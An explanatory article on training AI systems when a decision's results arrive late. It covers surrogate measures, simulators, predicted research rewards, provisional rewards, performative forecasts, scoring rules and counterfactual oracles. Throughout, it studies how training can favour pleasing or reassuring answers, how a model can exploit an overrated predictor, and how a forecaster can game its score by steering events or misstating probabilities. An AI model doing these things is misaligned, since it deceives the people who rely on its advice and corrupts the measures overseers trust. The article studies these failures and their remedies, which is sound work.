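Training can make a behaviour routine if the model already produces it occasionally, but it can't reward a behaviour that never occurs. With a success rate of 3.5%, eight attempts have a 25% chance of including a success. At 0.5%, the chance is 4%. This difference matters much more when each attempt takes three months. The maths result shows that even a starting rate of a few per cent doesn't guarantee rapid learning.

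SMB Bench gives some support to the view that systems can learn from delayed rewards, because rewards from just 64 continuations made Qwen much more consistent in protecting customers. But the researchers had also studied the business records and had written instructions telling Qwen to protect them. Training seems to have helped Qwen follow a good policy that people had already found, which is easier than discovering one from delayed results.

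Prior knowledge can also be wrong in a particular case. In one business, Grok 4.7 concluded that incomplete deliveries weren't reducing future orders, both in a normal quarter and in one where customers reacted. When they reacted, orders from the affected customers fell to between 11% and 20% of their original level, but the model's notes on the last day still listed the effect as unverified.

Clay and colleagues found that more detailed rewards could overcome a low initial success rate. When a separate language model awarded partial credit for correct steps in the maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate rose to 92.2%. But the researchers already knew the solution and had identified five valid steps towards it. When a decision's result is months away, whoever awards partial credit has to predict which steps will help, so the training signal again depends on foresight feedback.

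## Can the wait be shortened without restoring the incentive to please?

Developers who can't wait for a decision's result have four main ways to give a reward sooner. They can base the reward on early measurements that predict the result, simulate the result, train on past events whose results are known, or give a provisional reward and correct it later. All four make training much faster. But an immediate rating is also a prediction of the result, so a shortcut helps only if its prediction is harder to game than the rater's.

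### Early measurements that predict later ones

Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. Lower blood pressure, for example, can stand in for fewer strokes. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang show how to combine several early measurements into one prediction. Researchers start with past cases where they know both the early measurements, S, and the eventual outcome, Y. They then work out the average outcome for each set of measurements:

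h(s) = average Y among past cases with S = s

In a new trial, they collect the early measurements, calculate h(S) for each person and compare the two groups:

estimated effect = average h(S) with treatment − average h(S) without treatment

The economists tried this on a job-training programme in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years from just the first year and a half of employment data, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

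The method assumes that, among people with the same early measurements, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome. If the treatment also affects the outcome in ways the early measurements don't capture, the index misses that part of the effect. The method also assumes that the link between early and late results is the same in the new trial as in the old data.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out the reasoning behind a famous failure in heart medicine. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm, so drugs that suppressed the extra beats looked likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this on patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour.

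According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received the drugs encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after a mean follow-up of 10 months. Patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the total mortality of those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times the risk of death from a rhythm disturbance (1.7 to 7.9). The drugs had suppressed the extra heartbeats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992, again because of higher mortality.

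A surrogate index could miss this. Suppose that 10% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of those with few. A drug that moves every patient from the first group to the second appears to cut mortality by 6 percentage points. If the drug also causes fatal rhythms that add 8 points, mortality rises from 10% to 12%. The index still shows a 6-point improvement, because the fatal rhythms don't change the count of extra beats.

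Extra beats could still be a useful warning sign in untreated patients. The surrogate failed for particular drugs, and a trial of those drugs revealed the failure. Such trials are harder to rely on when training an AI system, because training tries a huge number of behaviours and keeps the ones that score best. The early measurements would have to capture the whole effect of every behaviour that training might find. In the used-car example, a buyer's contentment after a week might predict a good purchase as long as assistants are candid. Once training rewards contentment, it favours cheerful answers, and contentment no longer predicts much about the purchase.

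*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes how Spotify used predicted long-term results to recommend podcasts. The system predicts how much someone will listen to a show over the following months, and uses this alongside short-term measures such as whether they play it. A/B tests showed a substantial improvement in long-term listening. Listening is an imperfect stand-in for satisfaction, since people also return to things out of habit. But because the system only chooses among existing podcasts, it has few ways to distort the link between early and late behavior, many fewer than an assistant that writes its own messages.

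### Simulated consequences

A simulator can supply an outcome within seconds. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, even an assistant trained on outcomes simulated by its own model gave much better advice than one trained on immediate feedback.

However, the simulator only had to report whether a product met a requirement, which is much easier than predicting whether a gearbox will last a year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt as the situation develops.

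Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt prevents the assistant from influencing the simulator's estimates, but training can still exploit errors already in them, because the assistant's recommendation determines which estimates affect its reward. If the simulator overestimates the reliability of one brand of car, the assistant earns a high reward by recommending that brand, without lying to anyone, so training makes the recommendation more common.

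These mistakes can come from the way developers train the simulator. Because rare outcomes are hard to count, developers may show a judge two possible outcomes and ask which is closer to what really happened. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that training on these answers can badly damage an accurate simulator, even when the judge always tells the truth.

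In their test, a simulated robot arm pushes a small cube towards a goal, past an object it should not touch. Each push ends in one of 12 events, defined by where the cube lands, whether it touches the object and whether it falls. The result depends on friction, control delays and small position errors. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these for each push, which gave them the exact probability of every event in the simulation. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict these probabilities without information about the friction, delays or position errors. On new layouts, its estimate of the chance of an accident was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

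They then continued training it on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula common in preference learning:

chance that event i beats event j = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

Here p(i) is the model's probability for event i. An event can win comparisons even if it never happens. Suppose a cube lands on the left 50% of the time and on the right 50% of the time, but never in the middle. Whenever the cube lands on the right, "middle" beats "left" because it is closer to the truth. So "middle" wins half of its comparisons with "left" and, for the same reason, half with "right". "Left" and "right" also beat each other equally often. The formula fits these results best when all three events have the same probability, so the middle gets 33% although the cube never lands there.

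The table shows how much probability the models gave to events that none of the 80 combinations produced, after training on 64 comparisons or outcomes per push. Some methods have two figures because the researchers repeated them with different feedback.

| Training after the accurate start | Probability on events that never occurred |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry formula | 39.0% and 43.1% |
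| Comparisons, formula that includes the judge's rule | 0.5% and 0.6% |
| Actual outcomes | 0.4% |
| Outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions | 1.1% |

For every amount of feedback Shi and colleagues tried, the Bradley-Terry figure was between 33 and 43%, while no other method exceeded 1.4%. More comparisons didn't help, because even the formula's best fit was wrong. The researchers had calculated before training that this fit would place an average of 37.9% on events that never occurred.

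The practical damage was smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the misplaced events were accidents, so the model became too cautious and wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Resetting the safety threshold fixed most of this, but that requires knowing the true probabilities. With four physically impossible events removed, about 29 points of the shift remained, but the average loss from using the old threshold was small. The experiment shows that people's comparisons of outcomes can't replace the outcomes themselves. However, it covers only one simulated task and one small model, and it doesn't show that chatbots make distorted simulators merely because developers trained them on preferences between answers.

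### Rewarding predicted research results

A system trained against a predictor can also make the predictor less reliable without changing it. Lin, Wang and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), where they trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to the training of other language models. Testing one proposal could take about 45 hours on a high-end chip, and they estimated that testing the 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost more than $16 million. They instead used another model, GPT-6 Sol, to predict how much each proposal would help, and gave it the results of 100 real experiments to work from. The reward was this prediction, adjusted for novelty and validity.

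At first, the predictor correctly chose the better of two proposals 72% of the time. After 128 training steps with the same 100 records, its accuracy on the new proposals had fallen to 37%, worse than chance. The predictor hadn't changed, but training had moved Qwen towards proposals that the predictor overrated.

For example, the predictor estimated that one change to the training of NanoChat, a small model, would produce a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on the researchers' scale, but it actually produced a loss of 1.46. The share of Qwen's training proposals for NanoChat that included this change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64.

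Lin and colleagues dealt with this by stopping periodically to test the proposals that the predictor rated most highly and add the real results to its records. The share of NanoChat proposals using the bad change fell to 8%, and the predictor's accuracy after 128 steps was 61%. Which proposals they tested mattered a great deal. The table gives the average real improvement on new tasks after 96 steps, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, for language models that write one token at a time. All three trained versions used 200 real experiments.

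| Version | Average real improvement |
|---|---|
| Qwen before training | −7.9 |
| Trained with a fixed set of records | 14.8 |
| Trained with checks on random proposals | 10.8 |
| Trained with checks on the highest-rated proposals | 17.1 |

Predicted rewards were useful here, since even the version with fixed records did far better than the original model. The checks also required few experiments, with just 69 new ones supporting rewards for more than 14,000 proposals between steps 40 and 96. But each experiment took only hours or days. If each result took a year to arrive, the three rounds of checks used here would take at least three years.

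### Events that have already happened

Old news can provide real outcomes with no wait. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) at the data company Lightning Rod Labs trained a model to predict events from the point of view of a past date. They collected news articles published before that date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model gave a probability for each question using only the earlier information. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to determine what had happened, without access to the forecasts.

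The reward was the logarithmic score:

reward = y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Honest probabilities earn the highest average score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, while an overconfident forecast of 90% scores −0.76. For each question, the model made four forecasts, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four.

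Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on later questions, including 293 that people wrote for the forecasting website Metaculus. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

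| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, not trained this way | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model barely helped, so the improvement didn't come simply from averaging out random errors. However, the original model was a weak starting point, doing little better than always answering 50%. The questions also covered only events days or weeks away, so the results don't show that the method works for events a year away.

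The method assumes that the model doesn't affect the events it forecasts. This is safe during training, because a forecast made today can't change an election that has already taken place. It is less safe after deployment, when people may act on a forecast and change the event. The model also couldn't influence Gemini's verdict on what happened. Gemini could misread the news, but its errors would not depend on how persuasive the forecast was.

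The main danger is that the answer leaks into the training data. If it does, the model can earn a high reward by remembering what happened, and will do much worse on events that are still in the future. There are at least three ways for this to happen:

- The model may have read about the event during its original training. Turtel and colleagues report using only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Qwen3 came out in April 2025, after all the training questions' dates, so this protection depends on the cutoff being accurate.
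- An article may carry an early date but contain later information, for example because the publisher updated it. The researchers removed articles with missing or ambiguous dates, but this wouldn't catch a silent update.
- The choice of questions may give away the answer. The researchers wrote questions using only earlier information, but discarded any that they couldn't resolve with confidence. If events that happened were easier to confirm than events that didn't, the remaining questions would contain too many that resolved as "yes".

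The original model's poor score on Metaculus is some evidence that it hadn't memorized many of the answers, because it should have done much better if it had. A stronger test would use questions about events that hadn't happened when training finished.

Past events are also better for teaching a system to predict than for teaching it to act. An archive of car sales shows how each car turned out, but not what would have happened if an assistant had told the buyer to get an inspection. To reward new advice, developers would have to estimate that result, so they would again depend on a prediction.

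### Provisional rewards

Developers could also reward an action immediately with their best guess, then revise the reward as evidence arrives. An AI system might finish a task in an hour and be rewarded the same day. If a serious mistake in the work came to light six months later, the developers would lower the reward. Supporters expect this to appeal to AI companies, because the provisional reward keeps training fast while the revisions encourage better long-term planning. A sceptic could reply that competing companies will prioritise whatever they can train quickly and skip most of the revisions.

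For the simple learning rule in which each update is the reward times g, the change that makes an action more likely, the revision is straightforward. If G is the guess and R is the final reward, then:

first update = G × g

later correction = (R − G) × g

The two updates add up to R × g, the update the final reward would have produced. This is exact only if the same g still applies when the correction arrives, which is unlikely after months of further training.

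Another problem is that corrections may arrive too rarely to outweigh new ratings. In the used-car example, the cheerful answer earns 9 points before purchase and the candid answer earns 6. A year later, the cheerful answer's reward needs a correction of −5 on average, while the candid answer's needs none. If the assistant gives both answers equally often, each new pair of ratings favours the cheerful answer by 3 points, and each correction to a cheerful answer from the previous year takes away 5. The corrections outweigh the new ratings only if more than 60 arrive for every 100 new pairs of ratings.

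If the number of buyers doubles every year, this year's ratings outnumber last year's corrections two to one, so training keeps favouring the cheerful answer. The same happens if more than 40% of buyers never report back. The AI also keeps the reward for any lie that nobody discovers, so it is unclear whether revisions teach honesty or better concealment.

Corrections are more useful if developers also use them to improve the guess. Once they learn that cheerful answers average 4 points after a year, they can give new ones about 4 points immediately. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this on Spotify data in *Impatient Bandits*. They updated their prediction of a podcast's long-term success as each day's listening data came in, and identified successful podcasts better than methods that waited two months for the full result or relied on short-term measures. But an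 assistant can find new ways to mislead people, and the improved guess won't account for those until their consequences are observed.

### What can the system influence?

Most of these shortcuts replace the outcome with a prediction of it, either from the start or until a correction arrives. It therefore matters how much the trained system can influence the prediction that sets its reward. Past events provide real outcomes, but only for decisions someone has already made.

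A system can gain reward by changing the evidence used to predict the outcome. For example, if a buyer's early satisfaction is used to predict the later outcome, an assistant can raise the prediction by reassuring the buyer. Using a simulator that has no access to the conversation prevents this, as does using a record of events that ended before training began. The system can also gain reward by choosing actions that the predictor already overrates, as happened with Qwen's research proposals. Keeping the predictor separate doesn't prevent this, so developers still have to wait for new outcomes from the actions it rates most highly.

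## What happens when a forecast changes the event it is scored on?

A published forecast of a future event can change that event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that predicts the fastest route away from a concert. So many drivers follow its advice that the route becomes congested. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return.

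A prediction is performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. When its predictions are performative, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can raise its score by making events easier to predict, as well as by predicting them better.

### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce valid economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument and the 1954 replies by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and by Herbert Simon, who studied elections.

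Let f(p) be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast is still correct after publication if f(p) = p, and p is then called a fixed point. On a graph of f, with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and probabilities from 0 to 1 up the side, fixed points are where the line meets the diagonal. The line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the probability jump, the line has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and at least one forecast will be correct even after everyone has read it.

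For example, suppose a candidate's supporters are more likely to vote if they expect to win, and the candidate's chance of winning is:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

In one example, a candidate has a 20% chance of winning if the forecast is 0% and an 80% chance if it is 100%. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 50%. The existence of such a forecast answers Morgenstern's claim that correct forecasts are impossible, but it doesn't show how to find one or why a forecaster would publish it.

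### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

In 2020, Perdomo and three colleagues, including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, adapted the idea to machine learning. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people are using that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss, or error, on data D. The performative risk is the average loss on the data the model itself brings about:

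PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from its deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is fairly easy to check because developers can retrain on the current data and see whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to check because they would have to know how the world would react to every other model.

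In the election example, the model is just the number p. A forecast of 50% is stable, because the candidate then wins half the time and no other forecast would do better on those results. But it isn't optimal. If the loss is the squared error, the performative risk is:

PR(p) = f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p)

The average squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.20 for a forecast of 0 or 100%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a change in error into learning, which means fitting the existing data better, and steering, which means moving the world towards data that are easier to fit. If the forecaster switches from 50% to 100%, the error on the old results would double from 0.25 to 0.50. But the new forecast also changes the results, which lowers the error by 0.30, to 0.20, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

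Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. If the first forecast is 0, the candidate wins 20% of the time, so the next forecast is 20%. That raises the chance of winning to 32%, then 39%, and so on towards 50%. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ / β

- ε (sensitivity) is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
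- γ (strong convexity) is how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values for a given set of data.
- β (smoothness) is how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and so the correction that training makes.

Retraining therefore converges to a stable point if people react weakly to the model, one set of parameters clearly fits the data best, and small changes in the data don't cause large corrections. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the election example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so each round removes at least 40% of the remaining distance.

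Retraining can fail when people react strongly to a forecast. Suppose a forecast of p gives a candidate a chance of f(p) = 1 − p of winning, as might happen if supporters stay at home when they expect to win. A forecast of 20% raises the candidate's chance to 80%. Retraining then moves the forecast to 80%, which lowers the chance to 20%, and the forecast alternates between the two forever, although 50% would be correct.

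### Why an honest forecast can get a worse score

A scoring rule gives a forecast a score once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster can't expect a higher score than the one for reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Squared error (where lower is better) and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. For squared error, this is easy to see when the event has a fixed probability q:

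expected squared error = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The forecaster controls only the second term, so honesty is best. This reasoning assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper. When the event's probability q depends on the forecast p, the forecaster controls both terms.

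| Forecast | Actual chance of winning | Error from uncertainty | Error from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. A forecaster that maximises its score will falsely announce that the candidate is certain to win or certain to lose, and will push the election in that direction. The logarithmic score reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Its penalty for calling an event certain and being wrong is unlimited, so the best-scoring forecasts are about 84% and 16%, which lead to actual chances of winning of about 70% and 30%.

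Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the world could respond in a way that makes a dishonest forecast score higher. This is true even if a change in the forecast always causes a smaller change in the event's probability. They also prove that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0 or 1.

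They also limit how large the dishonesty can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, their bound reduces to:

|forecast − actual probability| ≤ s × |forecast − 0.5|

Here s is the most that the event's probability can change per unit change in the forecast. If s is 0.1, the best-scoring forecast differs from the event's actual probability by at most 5 percentage points. Suppose the honest forecast is 70%. A score-maximiser would forecast 72.5%, and the actual probability would be 70.25%. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little reason to lie. In the election example, s is 0.6, so the maximum error is 30 points, but the actual error is 20 because a forecast can't go above 100%.

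The incentive can also work against prevention. Suppose a patient's chance of returning to hospital is 1 − 0.25p, where p is the forecast risk, because staff offer more follow-up care when the forecast is higher. The honest forecast is 80%, which matches the risk it produces. A forecast of 75% leads staff to do less and raises the actual risk to 81.25%. The model still gets a slightly better expected score for understating the risk, because the patient's return is now closer to certain and so easier to predict.

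Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated responses to see how large the errors might be with more outcomes. Across 948 cases, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, and the middle half of cases fell between 0.04 and 0.14. The simulated forecasters often had considerable influence, so these figures don't show how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

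A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But the rule has to penalize mistakes very unevenly. In the election example, an exponential rule could keep the error to 1 percentage point, but it would penalize the same small mistake about 22,000 times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. A model trained with such a rule could forecast poorly wherever the penalty is small. Any rule that guarantees small errors has a similar problem. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

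Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that does. This result, too, applies only to yes-or-no events, and only under his model of how forecasts affect them.

### When honesty isn't enough

An honest forecast can still cause harm if more than one honest forecast is possible. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published.

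The bank and its customers would much prefer 10%. But the forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so a reward for accuracy doesn't favour either. With retraining, a forecast that starts just below 60% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts just above 60% drifts up to 90%.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, raises a different problem. He proves that developers can always find calibrated forecasts (ones whose probabilities match the actual frequencies) efficiently, even if people's reactions make the probability jump. His method requires only that the outcome lies within a known range, but it may have to choose between forecasts at random. In one of his examples, the event's probability is:

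- p + 0.01 if the forecast p is 0.5 or less
- p − 0.01 if the forecast is above 0.5

No forecast is correct, because the probability always moves 1 point away from it. But a forecaster can choose at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number. The event then happens about half the time, as predicted, and the forecasts can pass every test based on a continuous function of the prediction. Yet they are useless for telling which events will happen, and their squared error is about 0.25. Always forecasting 0%, or always forecasting 100%, would reduce the error to 0.01 by making the event almost impossible or almost certain.

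Perdomo concludes that good forecasting in such settings requires steering outcomes as well as calibration. However, accuracy scores don't determine which outcome to steer toward. In his example, as in the election, forecasts of 0% and 100% score equally well but lead to opposite results. Someone has to decide which result is better, and scoring for accuracy was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

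### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward a forecast only when it had no chance to influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. After each answer, a random process decides what happens next:

- Usually, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people see its answer.
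- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic checker waits for the event, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a score. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

A counterfactual oracle can't know whether people will read its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody did. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to make its answer come true, because what happens after people read it doesn't affect the reward.

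Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made a fixed profit. If the forecast was public, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its forecasts, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. For example, if a company would make 6 when nobody saw the forecast, the network predicted 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

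An oracle that predicts what will happen if nobody listens to it has a serious drawback for someone deciding whether to invest, but it suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them.

The main drawback is that the oracle learns only from answers that are hidden from people. If developers hide 1 answer in 100, 10,000 forecasts provide only 100 training examples, each of which may take months to resolve. People also have to go without the hidden answers. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The design also assumes that the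 oracle can't corrupt the automatic checker.

### Leaving the forecast's influence out of training

Developers could instead score every forecast but keep its influence out of the calculation that adjusts the model. In the election example, the slope of the squared error has two parts:

slope = 2 × (p − f(p)) + 0.6 × (1 − 2p)

The first part comes from the gap between the forecast and the actual probability, and the second from the forecast's effect on the election. At a forecast of 60%, the actual probability is 56%, so the first part is +0.08, which pushes the forecast down towards the actual probability. The second part is −0.12, which pushes the forecast up towards certainty. The total is −0.04, so ordinary optimisation would raise the forecast further above the actual probability. If the training process drops the second part, the forecast falls until it reaches 50%.

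Researchers call this cut a stop-gradient, as in the post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023). Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeatedly updating a forecast while treating the event's probability as fixed leads to an honest forecast. Which honest forecast it reaches depends on where training starts, so the newspaper's AI could still end up at 90%. But the training doesn't reward it for preferring one honest forecast to another.

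The cut works only if developers can separate a forecast's effect on the event from its score. Suppose a model publishes forecasts of live events and reinforcement learning favours those that score well. Each score already includes the forecast's effect on the event, so training would favour forecasts of 0% and 100% in the election example, even if nobody programmed the model to influence the election.

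Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways the influence could return, though these are possibilities rather than observed behaviour. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. Companies might keep the models with the best records, which would favour models that make their forecasts come true. A model trained only on past events, like the forecaster of Turtel and colleagues, might also start exploiting its influence once it is in use and has information showing that it can affect the outcome.

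It would help to know how much a forecast influences the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when developers can estimate this from ordinary records. The records must include the forecasts as well as the facts about each case and its outcome. Even then, if a bank's model always gives the same forecast for the same kind of customer, developers may not be able to tell from the records whether customers defaulted because of their finances or because the forecast led to a higher interest rate.

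Adding some randomness to the forecasts can separate the two. In the election example, forecasts of 40% and 60% lead to winning chances of 44% and 56%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 270 similar elections with each forecast, by the standard formula for comparing two averages. That many trials would be feasible for loans but not for national elections. Adding randomness also requires publishing some forecasts that the developers know to be slightly wrong.

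### Making forecasters compete

A forecast often influences events through one person's decision. When it does, the forecaster can predict what would happen under each option, and the decision-maker can pick the option with the best predicted result. Each prediction is conditional on its option being chosen, so announcing it shouldn't change whether it is correct.

However, the forecaster can still gain by influencing the choice. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance. With honest forecasts, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B. The forecaster's expected score then rises to −0.56, because its forecast for B is honest and B is easier to predict. Nobody tries A, so the false forecast is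 never exposed. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the others' average score from each one's own:

final score = own score − average score of the other forecasters

Choosing an option that is easier to predict raises every forecaster's score equally, so none gains from it. Suppose one forecaster lies that A has a 20% chance, another honestly says 50%, and the decision-maker goes by the more favourable forecast for each option, so it still chooses A. The liar's expected score is −0.92 and the honest forecaster's is −0.69. After each other's scores are subtracted, the liar has −0.22 and the honest forecaster has +0.22. If both lie, either can gain by telling the truth. Hudson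 proves that with this method, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker picks the best option. He also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

He tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately included the effect of each forecast on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. In a second test, he started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum competition between two different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster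 and further than removing the forecast's influence from training did.

The theory assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and the experiments cover only a small artificial world. Forecasts about options that nobody chooses may remain inaccurate unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. The options also need to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not each dish, so a forecaster can still influence what the professor orders, for instance by predicting a disappointing lunch.

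Conditional forecasting also fails if the forecast affects events other than through the decision it informs. A bank could ask for the risk of default at each possible interest rate, which would remove the effect of the rate it chooses. But Kehrenberg and colleagues note that customers may also change their payment habits because they know the model exists, and conditioning on the interest rate doesn't account for that. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* confirms that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to produce correct forecasts even when conditioning removes the forecast's influence.

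### Betting on an event you can change

In a prediction market, many forecasters compete by trading contracts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of 30%. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market's forecast is close to honest if each trader can barely move the price, because no trader can then use the price to influence the event.

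A trader may be able to change the event, or the record of it, without moving the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an airport's official thermometer reads above 30°C, and someone buys 50,000 contracts at 10 cents each. If holding a heater near the sensor would raise the chance of that reading from 10% to 90%, the expected gain from doing so is 50,000 × $0.80 = $40,000, minus the cost of doing it and any punishment. The incentive depends on the size of the bet relative to the cost of changing the result, not on the trader's share of the market.

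Other traders might suspect tampering with the thermometer and bid the contract's price up to 90 cents. The price would then forecast the reading well but the weather badly. More honest traders wouldn't fix this, because the contract pays out on the reading.

A scoring rule gives an AI system that can act as well as forecast an incentive to make its forecasts come true. If the system predicts an event with 100% confidence and then makes it happen, its squared error is 0. Hiding the forecast doesn't remove this incentive, since the system can change the event without anyone reading what it predicted.

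## What if the system changes the people who will judge the outcome?

A forecaster can be useful without influencing anything, but an agent's job is to change events. A fitness assistant, for example, fails if its user gets no fitter. Developers therefore can't treat all influence as a fault, and have to ask which ways of earning a good score are legitimate. Suppose the assistant's reward is the user's rating after a year. It could earn a high rating by making the user fitter, by explaining why strength matters more than weight, or by slowly convincing the user that nobody their age gets fit anyway. The last two both change what the user wants, and developers can't tell from the rating alone which method the assistant used.

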